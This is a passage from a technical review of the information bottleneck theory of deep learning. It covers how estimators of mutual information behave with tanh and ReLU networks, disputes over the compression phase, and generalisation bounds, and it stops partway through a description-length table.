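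In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) therefore attribute the reported rises and falls in such networks to estimation error. When they repeated the 12-digit measurement with smaller and smaller bins, the curves flattened at 12 bits.

### Rounding one neuron

Saxe and colleagues, in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, used a three-neuron network to show how rounding can produce a rise and then a fall. The input X follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The hidden neuron computes h = tanh(wX), and 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 turn h into a rounded value T. Since X determines T, H(T|X) is zero and the binned information is just the entropy of T:

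I(X;T) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that h falls in bin i, which we can calculate exactly from the bell curve. The table gives the results for three weights, along with those for a ReLU neuron with bins of the same width.

| Weight w | Binned information, tanh (bits) | Binned information, ReLU (bits) | True information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.01 | 0.01 | Infinite |
| 1 | 4.87 | 3.3 | Infinite |
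| 100 | 1.15 | 6.8 | Infinite |

At w = 0.02, nearly all the tanh activations are so close to zero that they fall in the two middle bins, which show only the sign of X. At w = 1, the activations spread almost evenly over the 30 bins, and the information is close to its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. At w = 100, about 98.7% of the activations fall in the two outermost bins, which again show little more than the sign of X. A network that starts with small weights and ends with large ones will therefore appear to gain information and then lose it.

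ReLU has no upper limit where activations could pile up. It maps the negative half of the inputs to 0 and spreads the positive half over a range that grows with w. Once w is fairly large, doubling it spreads the positive half over twice as many bins. This adds one bit for those inputs, or half a bit on average across all inputs, so the binned information keeps rising as w grows.

The tanh result also depends on where the bins are. Saxe and colleagues spaced them evenly along the weighted sum that enters the tanh, which puts many narrow bins near −1 and 1. The information in the three-neuron model then kept rising with the weight. In the full 12-digit network, with the same training as before, the compression disappeared from most layers.

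### Whether finite precision is a fair measure

Rounding can be defended as a way to measure how complex a representation is at a given level of detail. If activations are read only to the nearest 0.07, a layer whose outputs sit in two tight groups takes fewer bits to record than one whose outputs are spread out. It also seems odd to count information that exists only in the twentieth decimal place. Saxe and colleagues accept that rounding is a common way to analyse systems without randomness, and cite Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby for the idea. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so infinite information is an idealisation.

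But the computer's precision is far finer than 30 bins, since a single-precision number can take about four billion (2³²) values. When Saxe and colleagues measured the 12-digit network at full machine precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits. Information fell only in the last and smallest layers near the very end of training, when the tanh outputs came so close to −1 or 1 that different values were rounded to the same number. This loss from finite precision was real, but it was much smaller and came much later than the reported compression phase.

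Any coarser scale is the researcher's choice, and the network's output may still depend on finer differences. A later layer can multiply a difference of 0.001 by a weight of 1,000, turning it into a difference of 1. To justify using 30 bins, a researcher would have to show that differences smaller than a bin don't affect the network's output, or that robustness to this much rounding predicts something else of interest, such as accuracy on new examples.

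### Noise added only for analysis

Instead of rounding, one can calculate the information as if each activation contained some random noise: T = h + Z, where Z is Gaussian with variance σ². The network itself still runs without noise. For a linear neuron h = wX with the same bell-curve input, the result is

I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²)

With added noise, the mutual information is finite, but it depends on the size of w relative to the noise. Saxe and colleagues illustrate the problem with a linear network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Dividing w₁ and multiplying w₂ by the same number leaves every output unchanged. But with σ = 1, the hidden neuron has 3.3 bits of information about the input at w₁ = 10, 0.5 bits at w₁ = 1, and 0.007 bits at w₁ = 0.1. All three networks compute the same function, so they generalise identically, and their true mutual information is also the same.

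Kernel density estimates make a similar assumption. They place a small Gaussian cloud around the activations of each training example and measure how much the clouds overlap. For P examples with activations h₁ to h_P, one such estimate, an upper bound on the noisy information, is

−(1/P) Σᵢ log₂ [(1/P) Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)]

This formula depends only on the distances between activations, measured in units of σ. The estimate is log₂ P if all the examples are far apart and zero if they all coincide. If the examples form a few tight clusters of equal size that are far apart, the estimate is the logarithm of the number of clusters. Geiger concludes that the width of the clouds plays the same role as the size of the bins.

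Estimates of the information a layer keeps about the label can also be badly wrong, even though this information is always finite. Geiger cites a kernel estimate of about 1 bit for the last layer of a network that classified 96.93% of MNIST digits correctly. If the ten digits are equally common, that accuracy requires at least 3.0 bits.

Rounding or noise that exists only in the analysis can also make estimates break the data processing inequality. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 for the four photographs. All of them fall in the same bin of width 0.067, so the estimate is 0 bits. The next neuron multiplies them by 20 and applies tanh, which gives about 0.20, 0.38, 0.54 and 0.66. These fall in four different bins, so the estimate rises to 2 bits. The second neuron received the exact activations, not the rounded ones, so the higher estimate does not mean that it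 created information.

A layer's width can have the same effect. Geiger describes a network with hidden layers of 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 neurons, in which the fourth layer had a higher estimate than the third throughout training, only because it was wider.

### Networks in which the information is finite

If the noise is part of the network, the next layer receives the noisy activations, so the information a layer keeps about the input is finite and its true values obey the data processing inequality. Goldfeld and colleagues built such networks by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to every hidden neuron. On MNIST, the average number of validation errors was 50 without noise, 51 at β = 0.1, 86 at β = 0.2 and about 2,200 at β = 0.5. With little noise, the layers also had activations similar to those of the ordinary network. A network with little noise is therefore a reasonable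 stand-in for the ordinary one, although the measured information still belongs to the noisy network.

The amount of noise also affects whether the information falls. Goldfeld and colleagues trained one noisy tanh neuron to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. As the weight grew, the activations for the first three inputs moved apart and then merged near −1. If the noise is small enough that all four inputs can be distinguished at first, the information drops from 2 bits to 1.5 when two of the activations merge, and to 0.81 when the third joins them. With much more noise, the activations still clustered, but the first three inputs were never distinguishable, so the information only rose as the two classes separated.

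Quantised networks, whose activations can take only a fixed set of values, need no added noise. The network itself does the rounding, so every later layer works with the rounded values. This let Lorenzen and colleagues compute the information exactly in their version of the 12-digit task. But exact values can still be uninformative in all but the smallest layers. Three neurons with 256 levels each have 16.8 million possible combinations, far more than enough to give each of the 4,096 patterns its own.

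Dropout looks like a more natural source of noise because many ordinary networks already use it. In its usual form, it switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, proved that this does not make the information finite. Let B be the list of which neurons are on, and Z the activations after dropout. Then

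I(X;Z) ≥ I(X;Z|B) − H(B)

With some probability every neuron stays on, and then Z carries infinite information about X. So the first term on the right is infinite, while H(B) is at most one bit per neuron. Other ways of choosing which neurons to switch off give the same result, unless they always cut the layer off from the input, which makes the information zero.

Continuous dropout instead multiplies each activation by a random number, for example from a Gaussian with mean 1. Adilova and colleagues proved that this makes the information finite under certain conditions. The noise shrinks with the activation, so a neuron whose activations are very close to zero receives almost none. The proof therefore requires the average of log|f(X)|, taken over inputs where the activation f(X) is not zero, to be finite, which prevents the activations from crowding too closely around zero. They showed that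 ReLU networks meet this condition if the inputs lie in a bounded region and their probability density has an upper limit.

In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) extended the result to tanh, sigmoid and other analytic functions (functions that a power series can describe around every point). By the data processing inequality, every layer after the first continuous dropout layer in a feedforward network then also keeps a finite amount of information about the input.

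These theorems cover a wide range of designs, but continuous dropout is less common than standard dropout. Users also normally switch dropout off after training, which makes the information infinite again. The 2026 team left it on while taking the dropout measurements for their comparison of about 500 trained models.

### Why wide layers need so many examples

Even when the information is finite, there may be far too few examples to estimate it. If each neuron's output is sorted into one of two bins, a layer of 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations. In an image network with a layer of this width, Goldfeld and colleagues found that two bins per neuron were enough to separate nearly all of the 10,000 MNIST images. The estimate then stays near 13.3 bits (log₂ 10,000), whatever the true value.

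Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* that, even when the noise is known exactly, the number of examples needed to estimate entropy to a given accuracy must grow exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case, though more slowly when there is more noise. Their estimator's error halves when the number of examples quadruples, which is the best possible rate.

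In practice, estimating the information can take fewer samples than the theoretical guarantee requires. For an error of about 0.8 nats (1.2 bits) in the noisy 12-digit network, the guarantee required four billion samples, but the estimate stopped changing at four million. That is still a lot for a network whose widest hidden layer has ten neurons.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found a limit that applies to every method. Suppose a method returns a lower bound on the mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the data look like. Then, from N examples, the bound will almost always be at most

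2 ln N + 5 nats

For 10,000 examples that is about 34 bits. To guarantee 100 bits, one would need about 90 trillion examples.

The reason is related to the birthday paradox. A sample of N items from a set much larger than N² will probably contain no repeats. The sample therefore looks the same whether the set is infinite or just large enough to make repeats unlikely, so a method that must never overstate the information has to allow for the smaller set. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof behind MINE, a popular estimator that trains a neural network to maximise a lower bound, whose developers had claimed that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially.

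They proposed giving up the guarantee and using a difference-of-entropies method, which trains one model to predict the activations without seeing the input and another to predict them from the input. The estimate is the gap between the two models' average losses. It can be large even with a feasible number of examples, but it may be too high or too low because each model is imperfect. The 2026 dropout experiments used this method, and Adilova and colleagues warn that their conclusions depend on the estimators they chose.

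### Estimating after compression

Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, reduce the number of dimensions before estimating mutual information. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but earlier work suggests that about 12 or 13 numbers are enough to describe how the digits vary. If an encoder could find such a description without losing information, the mutual information would be unchanged, and one could estimate it in the smaller space.

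They tested this on artificial images of rectangles and blurred spots, generated from two or four underlying numbers so that the true mutual information was known. With 5,000 examples, their best estimator, which uses the distances between neighbouring points, worked well on compressed images. The standard estimators they tried failed completely on the uncompressed images.

A small amount of Gaussian dropout after each layer kept the information finite in a real MNIST classifier. An autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a short code, reduced each image to four numbers, and principal component analysis did the same for each layer's activations.

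The compression can discard the information of interest. Butakov and colleagues prove that principal components analysis can lose any amount of it, because the directions with the most variation need not be the most informative. If one neuron varies widely at random and another varies slightly but reveals the input, keeping only the largest component discards the useful neuron. The compression also keeps only four numbers, while the digits seem to need 12 or 13. Even with a perfect estimator, the information between the compressed versions is therefore only a lower limit on the true value. It could fall during training because information moved out of a layer's four largest components, even if the layer lost none.

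Different methods can also give different results for the same network. In the 2023 dropout experiments, Adilova and colleagues found a fall in input information with their own estimator, but none with binning. They could not tell whether there were too few examples for binning to work or whether binning does not detect that kind of fall. Geiger argues that results from different estimators are not directly comparable, even when their information planes have the same axis labels.

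## Whether ordinary training compresses, and what causes it when it does

The network in the 2017 experiment used tanh, and rounding can make a tanh neuron with large weights seem to lose information it still carries. If this effect produced the compression phase, the phase should disappear when the same network uses an activation function that does not flatten at both ends.

### Tanh and ReLU

Saxe and colleagues ran this test in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They first reproduced both phases in a tanh network on the 12-digit task, using Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers. Input information rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, although this network also learned the task and did well on test patterns.

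ReLU activations have no upper limit, so bins from −1 to 1 would not cover them. Saxe and colleagues trained the network first, found the largest activation that occurred at any point in training, and divided the range up to that value into 100 equal bins.

They also trained larger networks on MNIST, with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 neurons, and used kernel density estimates instead of bins. Again the tanh network compressed and the ReLU network did not, except in its output layer, whose neurons use a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends like tanh.

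The results fit the three-neuron model, in which growing weights first raise and then lower the binned information of a tanh neuron but only raise that of a ReLU neuron. Histograms of the activations confirmed that the tanh neurons moved into the flat ends of the curve during training. This may also explain why training slows down during compression, because the slope of tanh is close to zero at the flat ends, so the gradients that reach earlier layers are small.

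### The reply from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied while the paper was under review for ICLR, a machine learning conference that posts its reviews publicly on OpenReview. Lorenzen and colleagues quote the reply's title, "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", and its main charge, "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". The reply included an example of a ReLU network that did show both phases.

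Saxe and colleagues responded with further experiments, using kernel density estimates and an estimator based on the distances between neighbouring points, and still found no compression with ReLU. Noshad and colleagues later applied their own new estimator to the ReLU counterexample and observed the two phases.

Shwartz-Ziv's more specific criticism, in his thesis, is that Saxe and colleagues used a single range of bins for all layers and epochs. Suppose the largest activation anywhere is 50, so that each of the 100 bins is 0.5 wide. If a layer's activations lie between 0 and 0.4 early in training, they all fall in one bin and the estimate is 0 bits. If they later grow tenfold, they spread over as many as nine bins and the estimate rises, even though their relative positions have not changed. With bins fitted to each layer at each epoch, the estimate would not rise.

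Shwartz-Ziv cites work with such adaptive bins in which some ReLU networks compressed, depending on their starting weights. He also cites Elad and colleagues, who found no compression when they trained a ReLU network on MNIST in the plainest way, but found it when they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay is common in practice, so it would be too strong to claim that ReLU networks never compress.

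The criticism of fixed bins is fair, but it applies to both sides. If growing weights can make a ReLU network seem to gain information with fixed bins, they can also make a tanh network seem to lose it. Neither experiment could show what happens to information the network itself loses.

### Linear networks and irrelevant inputs

Besides saturation, compression could occur because neurons become so strongly correlated that they duplicate one another, or because a layer stops responding to irrelevant parts of the input. Saxe and colleagues looked for such causes in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function, so their neurons cannot saturate.

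A "teacher" network with random weights produced the labels and added some noise to them. A "student" network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons then learned from 100 examples. With Gaussian inputs of variance 1/N and Gaussian noise of variance σ² added for the analysis, there is an exact formula for the input information:

I(X;T) = ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + sᵢ²/(Nσ²))

Here N is the number of inputs, and sᵢ measures how strongly the weights amplify the i-th independent direction of the input. With N = 100 and σ = 1, a direction with sᵢ = 10 contributes half a bit to the total. The total falls only if the directions that training weakens lose more bits than the others gain. In this experiment the total did not fall, and the student still learned a rule that worked well on new inputs.

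All input directions in this set-up vary by the same amount, and the teacher's weights are random, so no direction is an obvious one to discard. Saxe and colleagues therefore ran a variant in which only 30 of the 100 inputs affected the teacher's label.

The student's information about the 30 relevant inputs rose strongly during training. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. Its total information about the inputs showed no compression phase, because the gain in relevant information offset the loss of irrelevant information.

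This result supports the intuition behind the information bottleneck, since the network learned to discard irrelevant information. But it did so while it was still learning the relevant inputs, whereas the 2017 account has a separate compression phase after fitting. The result also shows that the total information a layer holds about the input is a poor test of the intuition, because that total can rise while the layer discards irrelevant information.

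### Training without randomness

According to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, random differences between batches make the weights diffuse, and this diffusion causes compression. Saxe and colleagues tested this by training each network in two ways. One used a single randomly chosen example at each step, and the other used the gradient over the entire training set, so its steps had no randomness.

The two methods gave largely the same paths through the information plane. With both methods, tanh networks compressed strongly and ReLU networks did not. The starting weights were still random, but compression did not require random training steps.

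Saxe and colleagues also checked the gradients for the change from drift to diffusion, in which batch-to-batch fluctuations overtake the average gradient. They found it in every network they examined, including linear networks and MNIST networks that did not compress, so the change does not cause compression by itself. This is consistent with Shwartz-Ziv's finding that this change and compression shift together as the batch size varies, because that finding comes from networks that do compress.

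### Noisy networks and clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues used their noisy networks to find out what makes the input information fall. In these networks it is finite and equals

I(X;T) = h(T) − average over x of h(T|X = x)

where h is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities. The first term measures how widely the layer's activations spread over all inputs, and the second how widely they spread for a single input because of the noise.

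To estimate the first term, they ran every input through the network and recorded the layer's activations just before the layer added its own noise. Because they knew the size of that noise, they could center a Gaussian of the right width on each recorded point and calculate the entropy of the resulting mixture. For the second term, they ran the same input through the network many times with fresh noise and repeated the calculation. The Gaussians in this method describe noise the network actually has, unlike those in the kernel estimates for ordinary networks.

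They then trained several versions of the 12-digit network:

| Network | Activations late in training | Input information |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh | Tight clusters | Rises, then falls |
| Tanh, with weights kept nearly orthonormal | No tight clusters | Almost no fall |
| Linear | Several clusters | Falls |
| ReLU | Many near zero, others far out | Roughly constant |

In the ordinary tanh network, the information in the three-neuron fifth layer rose until about epoch 28 as the activations moved apart. Around epoch 80 they began to cluster, and the information fell. Later the neurons saturated, which pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations, and the information fell further.

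The second row of the table is the best evidence that clustering causes the fall. A penalty that pushed the weights towards being orthonormal (vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another) kept most neurons from saturating. The clusters did not form and the compression disappeared, yet the network classified 98% of test patterns correctly, compared with 97% for the ordinary network.

Clusters also formed in the linear network, which has no saturation. Its layers narrow from 12 neurons to 2, which forces the inputs into fewer dimensions, whereas the hidden layer in Saxe and colleagues' linear experiment was as wide as the input. Linear networks can compress in some designs, although the narrowing network reached only 89% accuracy.

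With ReLU, negative sums all become zero, which brings many activations together. But positive activations can keep moving outward, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis lists the work of Goldfeld and colleagues among the studies that observed compression with ReLU, but they report almost none in the 12-digit network. However, they constructed an example with leaky ReLU, in which a two-neuron network learned to separate the numbers 1 to 4 from 5 to 8. The activations for 5 to 8 first spread out and then merged, and the information fell. They chose the starting weights to illustrate the effect, so the example proves that compression can happen without saturation but doesn't show that it is common.

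As with the single noisy neuron, the amount of compression depends on the noise. With the standard deviation of the noise doubled from 0.005 to 0.01, the tanh neurons still saturated and clustered, but the information fell only slightly.

### Why binned information measures clustering

For a whole layer, as for a single neuron, the binned input information equals the entropy of the bins if the network has no noise. The bins divide the layer's activation space into cells, and the entropy depends on how widely the inputs spread over them. If the 4,096 patterns of the 12-digit task each occupy their own cell, the entropy is 12 bits. If they gather evenly into 64 cells, it is 6 bits, and if they gather into two equal clusters that each fit in a cell, it is 1 bit. The entropy falls as the activations cluster, even if no two become identical.

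Goldfeld and colleagues calculated this entropy for their noisy networks too. It differed from the true mutual information, but the two rose and fell together. They concluded that earlier researchers, working with ordinary networks, had detected real clustering but mislabelled it as a loss of information.

However, binned entropy is an imperfect measure of clustering. It falls in the same way whether or not the inputs in a cluster share a label, and it also falls if all the activations shrink towards one point. In wide layers it may not change at all, as in the MNIST network, where two bins per neuron were enough to separate nearly all the images.

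Other measurements on the same network did reveal clustering. For most single neurons in the third layer, the binned entropy fell gradually over 128 epochs. Goldfeld and colleagues also compared the distances between images of the same digit with those between images of different digits. The first two layers did little to separate the two sets of distances, but the third and fourth layers, where each neuron receives input from the whole image, separated them after a single epoch. This comparison is more informative than a total in bits because it shows which inputs move together.

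### Exact results in quantised networks

Lorenzen and colleagues trained their quantised networks on the 12-digit task, running each 50 times for 8,000 epochs. These networks round their own activations, so the objection that the rounding exists only in the analysis does not apply. Each activation could take one of 256 values, spaced evenly between the smallest and largest activations in its layer in each epoch, so Shwartz-Ziv's objection to a single range does not apply either.

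| Layer | Tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier hidden layers | Almost constant information | Fitting, with little or no compression |
| Last hidden layer | Fitting and compression | Fitting, then a slight late rise in input information |
| Output layer | Fitting and compression | Fitting and compression |

The phases in the last hidden layer of the tanh network were less clearly separated than in the 2017 account, because a brief compression interrupted the fitting. The output layer compressed in every experiment, which is less surprising, because a well-trained classifier should give similar outputs to inputs with the same label and discard most other differences between them.

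Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the original results were not artefacts of binning. That seems right for the last hidden layer but too strong for the earlier ones. When they used 30 bins on an ordinary tanh network, both phases appeared in every layer, but the exact calculation showed hardly any change in the earlier layers.

A further test suggests that 30 bins are too coarse. Limiting each activation to 16 values made the information planes look more like those from ordinary binning, but the network fitted the data less well. Thirty bins are less than twice as fine as 16 values, so the original measurement probably ignored differences between activations that the network used.

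They also trained a ReLU network on MNIST with hidden layers of only 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons. Small compression phases appeared in the ReLU layers at around epoch 1,500, so exact compression can happen with ReLU when the layers are narrow enough. But the two-neuron layer limited accuracy to about 90%. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95%, and their hidden layers kept nearly all the information about which image they had received, so the information plane gave no useful picture of their training.

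### Larger networks and the published record

Butakov and colleagues studied a network closer to ordinary practice, an MNIST classifier with three convolutional layers and leaky ReLU. They found several smaller phases in which the layers' information about the input rose or fell, rather than a large compression phase after fitting. The number of phases seemed to vary from layer to layer.

The first compression began as the loss started to fall faster, whereas in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 2017 account, compression began once the error was already small and learning had slowed. Butakov and colleagues suggest that the phases reflect periods of faster and slower learning, but say this needs more evidence. Some of the apparent phases could also come from their method, which measures only compressed versions of the images and layers.

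Geiger's review lists 20 sets of experiments on classifiers. Six showed compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. Saturation alone cannot explain the split, since the six include networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU, such as a residual network that Darlow and Storkey studied, and the five include work by Yu and colleagues with sigmoid neurons, which saturate at both ends. Shwartz-Ziv has work among both the six and the five. With Alexander Alemi, he found no compression in a 2020 study of infinitely wide networks, which make many of the calculations manageable.

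Tallying these results would be a mistake because the experiments used different estimators, whose results are not directly comparable. The review also finds that convolutional layers seem to keep every example in the dataset distinguishable throughout training, so those layers' information about the input cannot actually have fallen for that dataset.

### A redefined compression term

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, propose redefining compression. Their theory relies on synergy, the information that several variables give together but not separately. For example, the XOR of two random bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Knowing one bit doesn't help predict the XOR, but knowing both determines it.

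In place of I(X;T), they use this complexity term:

C = (1/2N) Σᵢ [I(Xⁱ;Q) + I(X⁻ⁱ;Q)]

Here Xⁱ is one of the N input variables, such as a pixel, and X⁻ⁱ is all the others. Q combines the network's output with the label and gives more weight to pairs that occur together more often than by chance. The term is large when single inputs, or the inputs with one left out, carry a lot of information about Q. It is small when the network needs all its inputs at once.

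If a network predicts every XOR label correctly, Q is the label, all four information terms are zero, and C is 0. For a network that has learned to copy the first bit and ignore the second, two of the four terms are 1 bit and C is 0.5. The output has exactly 1 bit of information about the input in both cases, so the new term measures how a network combines its inputs rather than how much information it keeps about them.

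Westphal and colleagues compared the two measures on networks with five activation functions: tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU and two smooth variants of ReLU. Using bins, they found that the original measure fell only with tanh, in line with Saxe and colleagues, while the new measure fell with all five. The new measure also fell in small networks that learned addition, multiplication and three other polynomials, and in residual networks of 20 to 110 layers trained on CIFAR-10. The original measure, which they examined only at the last layer, showed little or no compression in these cases.

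The results for small networks are fairly robust to the choice of estimator. With kernel density estimates, the new measure still fell for all five activation functions, while the original one did not fall even for tanh. With a third estimator, both measures often fell, and the new one then tended to rise again. The results for residual networks are weaker, because neither alternative estimator gave an interpretable pattern for either measure. With a simpler formula for synergy, which leaves out the X⁻ⁱ terms, compression also appeared in many cases, but less consistently.

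The plots rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1, so they show the direction of a change but not its size in bits. The terms for X⁻ⁱ are also hard to estimate. For the residual networks, Westphal and colleagues reduced each image to 50 numbers and used 5,000 images with 30 bins per number. If the bins apply to 49 of these numbers jointly, nearly every image falls in its own cell, and the estimate of I(X⁻ⁱ;Q) is close to the entropy of the binned Q. About half of the complexity term could then fall because the outputs cluster, even if the network combines pixels as before.

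The new definition makes it easier to claim a compression phase, because C can fall without any layer losing information about its input. C depends only on inputs, outputs and labels, not on hidden layers, so each training run has one path through the information plane instead of one per layer. Once training accuracy is perfect, C depends only on the data, so it is the same for every network that has learned the task. Westphal and colleagues prove that, under the same assumption, their objective is never lower than the original one, but this does not make a fall in C evidence that I(X;T) has fallen. Their experiments may reveal a real regularity in how outputs come to depend on inputs, but it is different from the one Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported.

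### Which of the 2017 claims survive

The account of the fitting phase still holds almost unchanged. A classifier cannot become accurate unless its layers carry information about the label, although Geiger notes that a poor choice of estimator can hide the rise in this information.

The evidence supports a narrower version of the compression phase. In some networks, training draws activations into clusters, and saturating neurons make this much more likely. Clustering can destroy information if the network has its own noise or coarse rounding, and the exact results show this in the last hidden layer of a small tanh network. In ordinary networks with wide layers and fine precision, activations do cluster, but mostly without losing information. Compression can also happen while the network is still fitting the data, as it does for the irrelevant inputs in the linear network.

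Diffusion is not a general explanation for compression, because tanh networks compress just as strongly without batch noise. The noise may still affect when clusters form or how tight they become.

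## Whether compression explains generalisation

People who connect compression with generalisation may be making any of three claims. The first is that networks that compress more tend to do better on new inputs. The second is that compression is sufficient, so every network that compresses generalises. The third, which Tishby and Zaslavsky made in 2015, is that compression is necessary, so no network generalises without it. Correlations across many networks can support the first claim. A single network that compresses but fails on new inputs would refute the second, and a single network that generalises without compressing would refute the third.

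### Networks that break the pattern

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe and colleagues found that compression and good generalisation can each occur without the other. When they retrained the tanh network for the 12-digit task on only 30% of the data, its information about the input, estimated by binning, still fell substantially, but the network overfitted. They also found two linear networks whose information about the input followed similar paths, with no compression in either. One generalised well, while the other overfitted badly and lost information about the labels as it did so.

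| | Generalises well | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| Input information falls | Tanh network with ample data | Tanh network with 30% of the data |
| Input information does not fall | ReLU network, first linear network | Second linear network |

The overfitted tanh network counts against sufficiency, although its overfitting was modest. The encoder that memorises its training labels, which Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues described, is a more extreme case. The ReLU network and the first linear network count against necessity. (It is unclear what separated the two linear networks. Saxe and colleagues explain that overfitting is worst when there are as many examples as inputs, but they give 100 examples and 100 inputs for both.)

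Every cell of this table depends on bins or noise that the networks themselves don't have, so a defender of the theory could blame the measurement. Reversible layers avoid this problem. Such a layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs

a′ = a + F(b)

b′ = b + G(a′)

F and G can be any functions, because subtraction recovers the input: b = b′ − G(a′), and then a = a′ − F(b). Suppose a = 3, b = 2, F squares its input and G(a′) = ReLU(a′ − 5). The outputs are a′ = 3 + 4 = 7 and b′ = 2 + 2 = 4. Working backwards gives b = 4 − 2 = 2 and a = 7 − 4 = 3, even though neither squaring nor ReLU is invertible.

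Adilova and colleagues cite RevNets, image classifiers built from reversible layers, as networks that generalise at a state-of-the-art level. A stack of reversible layers loses no input information by any exact measure, so a network can generalise without losing input information in its hidden layers. The output still discards most of the information in the image, since a choice among ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits. Reversible layers can also move activations closer together without merging them, so this example bears less directly on geometric compression.

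Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues, in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018), looked for a relationship between compression and generalisation in larger nonlinear networks. They used a formula from statistical physics that gives the entropy of a wide layer without binning if its weights are random enough. To keep the weights random enough during training, they wrote each weight matrix as a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation, and trained only the stretches. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then has 1,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

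Gabrié and colleagues trained these networks on artificial data and concluded that the relationship between compression and generalisation "remains elusive". This counts against a simple version of the claim that the two go together. However, the networks were unusually restricted, and they still had to assume a small amount of noise in the analysis to keep the information finite.

### A bound for layers that learn from the data

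The counterexamples leave room for a more limited theory in which compression helps under stated conditions. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

generalisation error ≤ √[(2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples. As with the 2015 argument, the memorising encoder shows that this cannot hold when the layer learns from the same examples. Kawaguchi and colleagues, in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a better bound for layers fixed in advance and then extended it to learned ones.

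For fixed layers, the main term is √(I(X;T|Y)/n), where I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y) is the information a layer keeps about the input beyond what it provides about the label. If the labeller of the four photographs never makes a mistake, a layer that distinguishes all four has 1 bit of this superfluous information, and a layer that only separates cats from dogs has none. Under the theorem, going from 10 bits to 20 only about doubles the number of examples needed, whereas under the conjecture it raises the number about a thousandfold.

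For learned layers, the bound becomes

generalisation error ≤ G₃ √[((I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)) ln 2 + G₂) / n] + G₁/√n

Here φ is the encoder (the function that the layers up to T compute) and S is the training set. I(φ;S) measures how much information the encoder contains about its training examples. G₂ and G₃ grow at most logarithmically with n, and G₁ grows roughly with the square root of I(φ;S). The bound holds for every hidden layer, so we can use the layer that gives the lowest value.

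The term I(φ;S) in the bound accounts for memorisation by measuring how much information the encoder φ contains about the training set S. If the labels are coin flips and the encoder has memorised all n of them, I(φ;S) is at least n bits. Even after division by n, the term doesn't shrink with more data, so the bound no longer guarantees a small generalisation error.

The theorem assumes a bounded loss, independent examples from one source, and a finite number of possible inputs and encoders. The last condition holds on computers, but the information can still be very large. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore also allow researchers to round the activations into bins, which adds 2C to the bound, where C is the most that rounding can change the loss on any example. Wider bins reduce the measured information but increase C, so researchers can't freely choose bins that merely make a network look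 compressed.

The theorem shows that a network generalises if its activations carry little superfluous information and its encoder depends little on the training set. It does not show that these conditions are necessary, because a network can generalise well even when the theorem's upper limit on its generalisation error is high. Kawaguchi and colleagues call controlling the bottleneck one way to control generalisation error, but not a necessary one. A small generalisation error also does not guarantee high accuracy, since a network that gives every input the same output meets both conditions.

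Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, derives other bounds that depend on three factors: the information that irreversible layers lose, the largest possible loss, and the entropy of the features given the labels.

### Information in the weights

A separate line of research studies I(φ;S), the information the weights hold about the training set, instead of the information the activations hold about an input. Achille and Soatto took this approach in 2017, and Saxe and colleagues suggest that it may avoid the problem of infinite information. Unlike the activations of a trained network, the weights come from a process with random elements, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

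A single weight shows when the information is finite. Suppose that training sets w to the average of n random numbers with variance 1, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Then

I(S;w) = ½ log₂(1 + 1/(nσ²))

With n = 100 and σ = 0.1, the weight contains half a bit of information about the training set. With σ = 0.01 it contains 3.3 bits, and as σ approaches zero the information grows without limit. So measuring information in the weights instead of the activations gives a finite value only if training is random in the right way or the weights have limited precision. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about deterministic training.

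Using description length, the number of bits needed to write something down, avoids the need to estimate mutual information. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the training inputs, but only Alice has the labels. They also share the network design, the starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, Bob trains the network on everything received so far, and the network's predictions determine the code for the next block. A label to which the network gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to send.

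For example, suppose there are 800 yes-or-no labels:

| Block | Probability given to each correct label | Cost (bits) |
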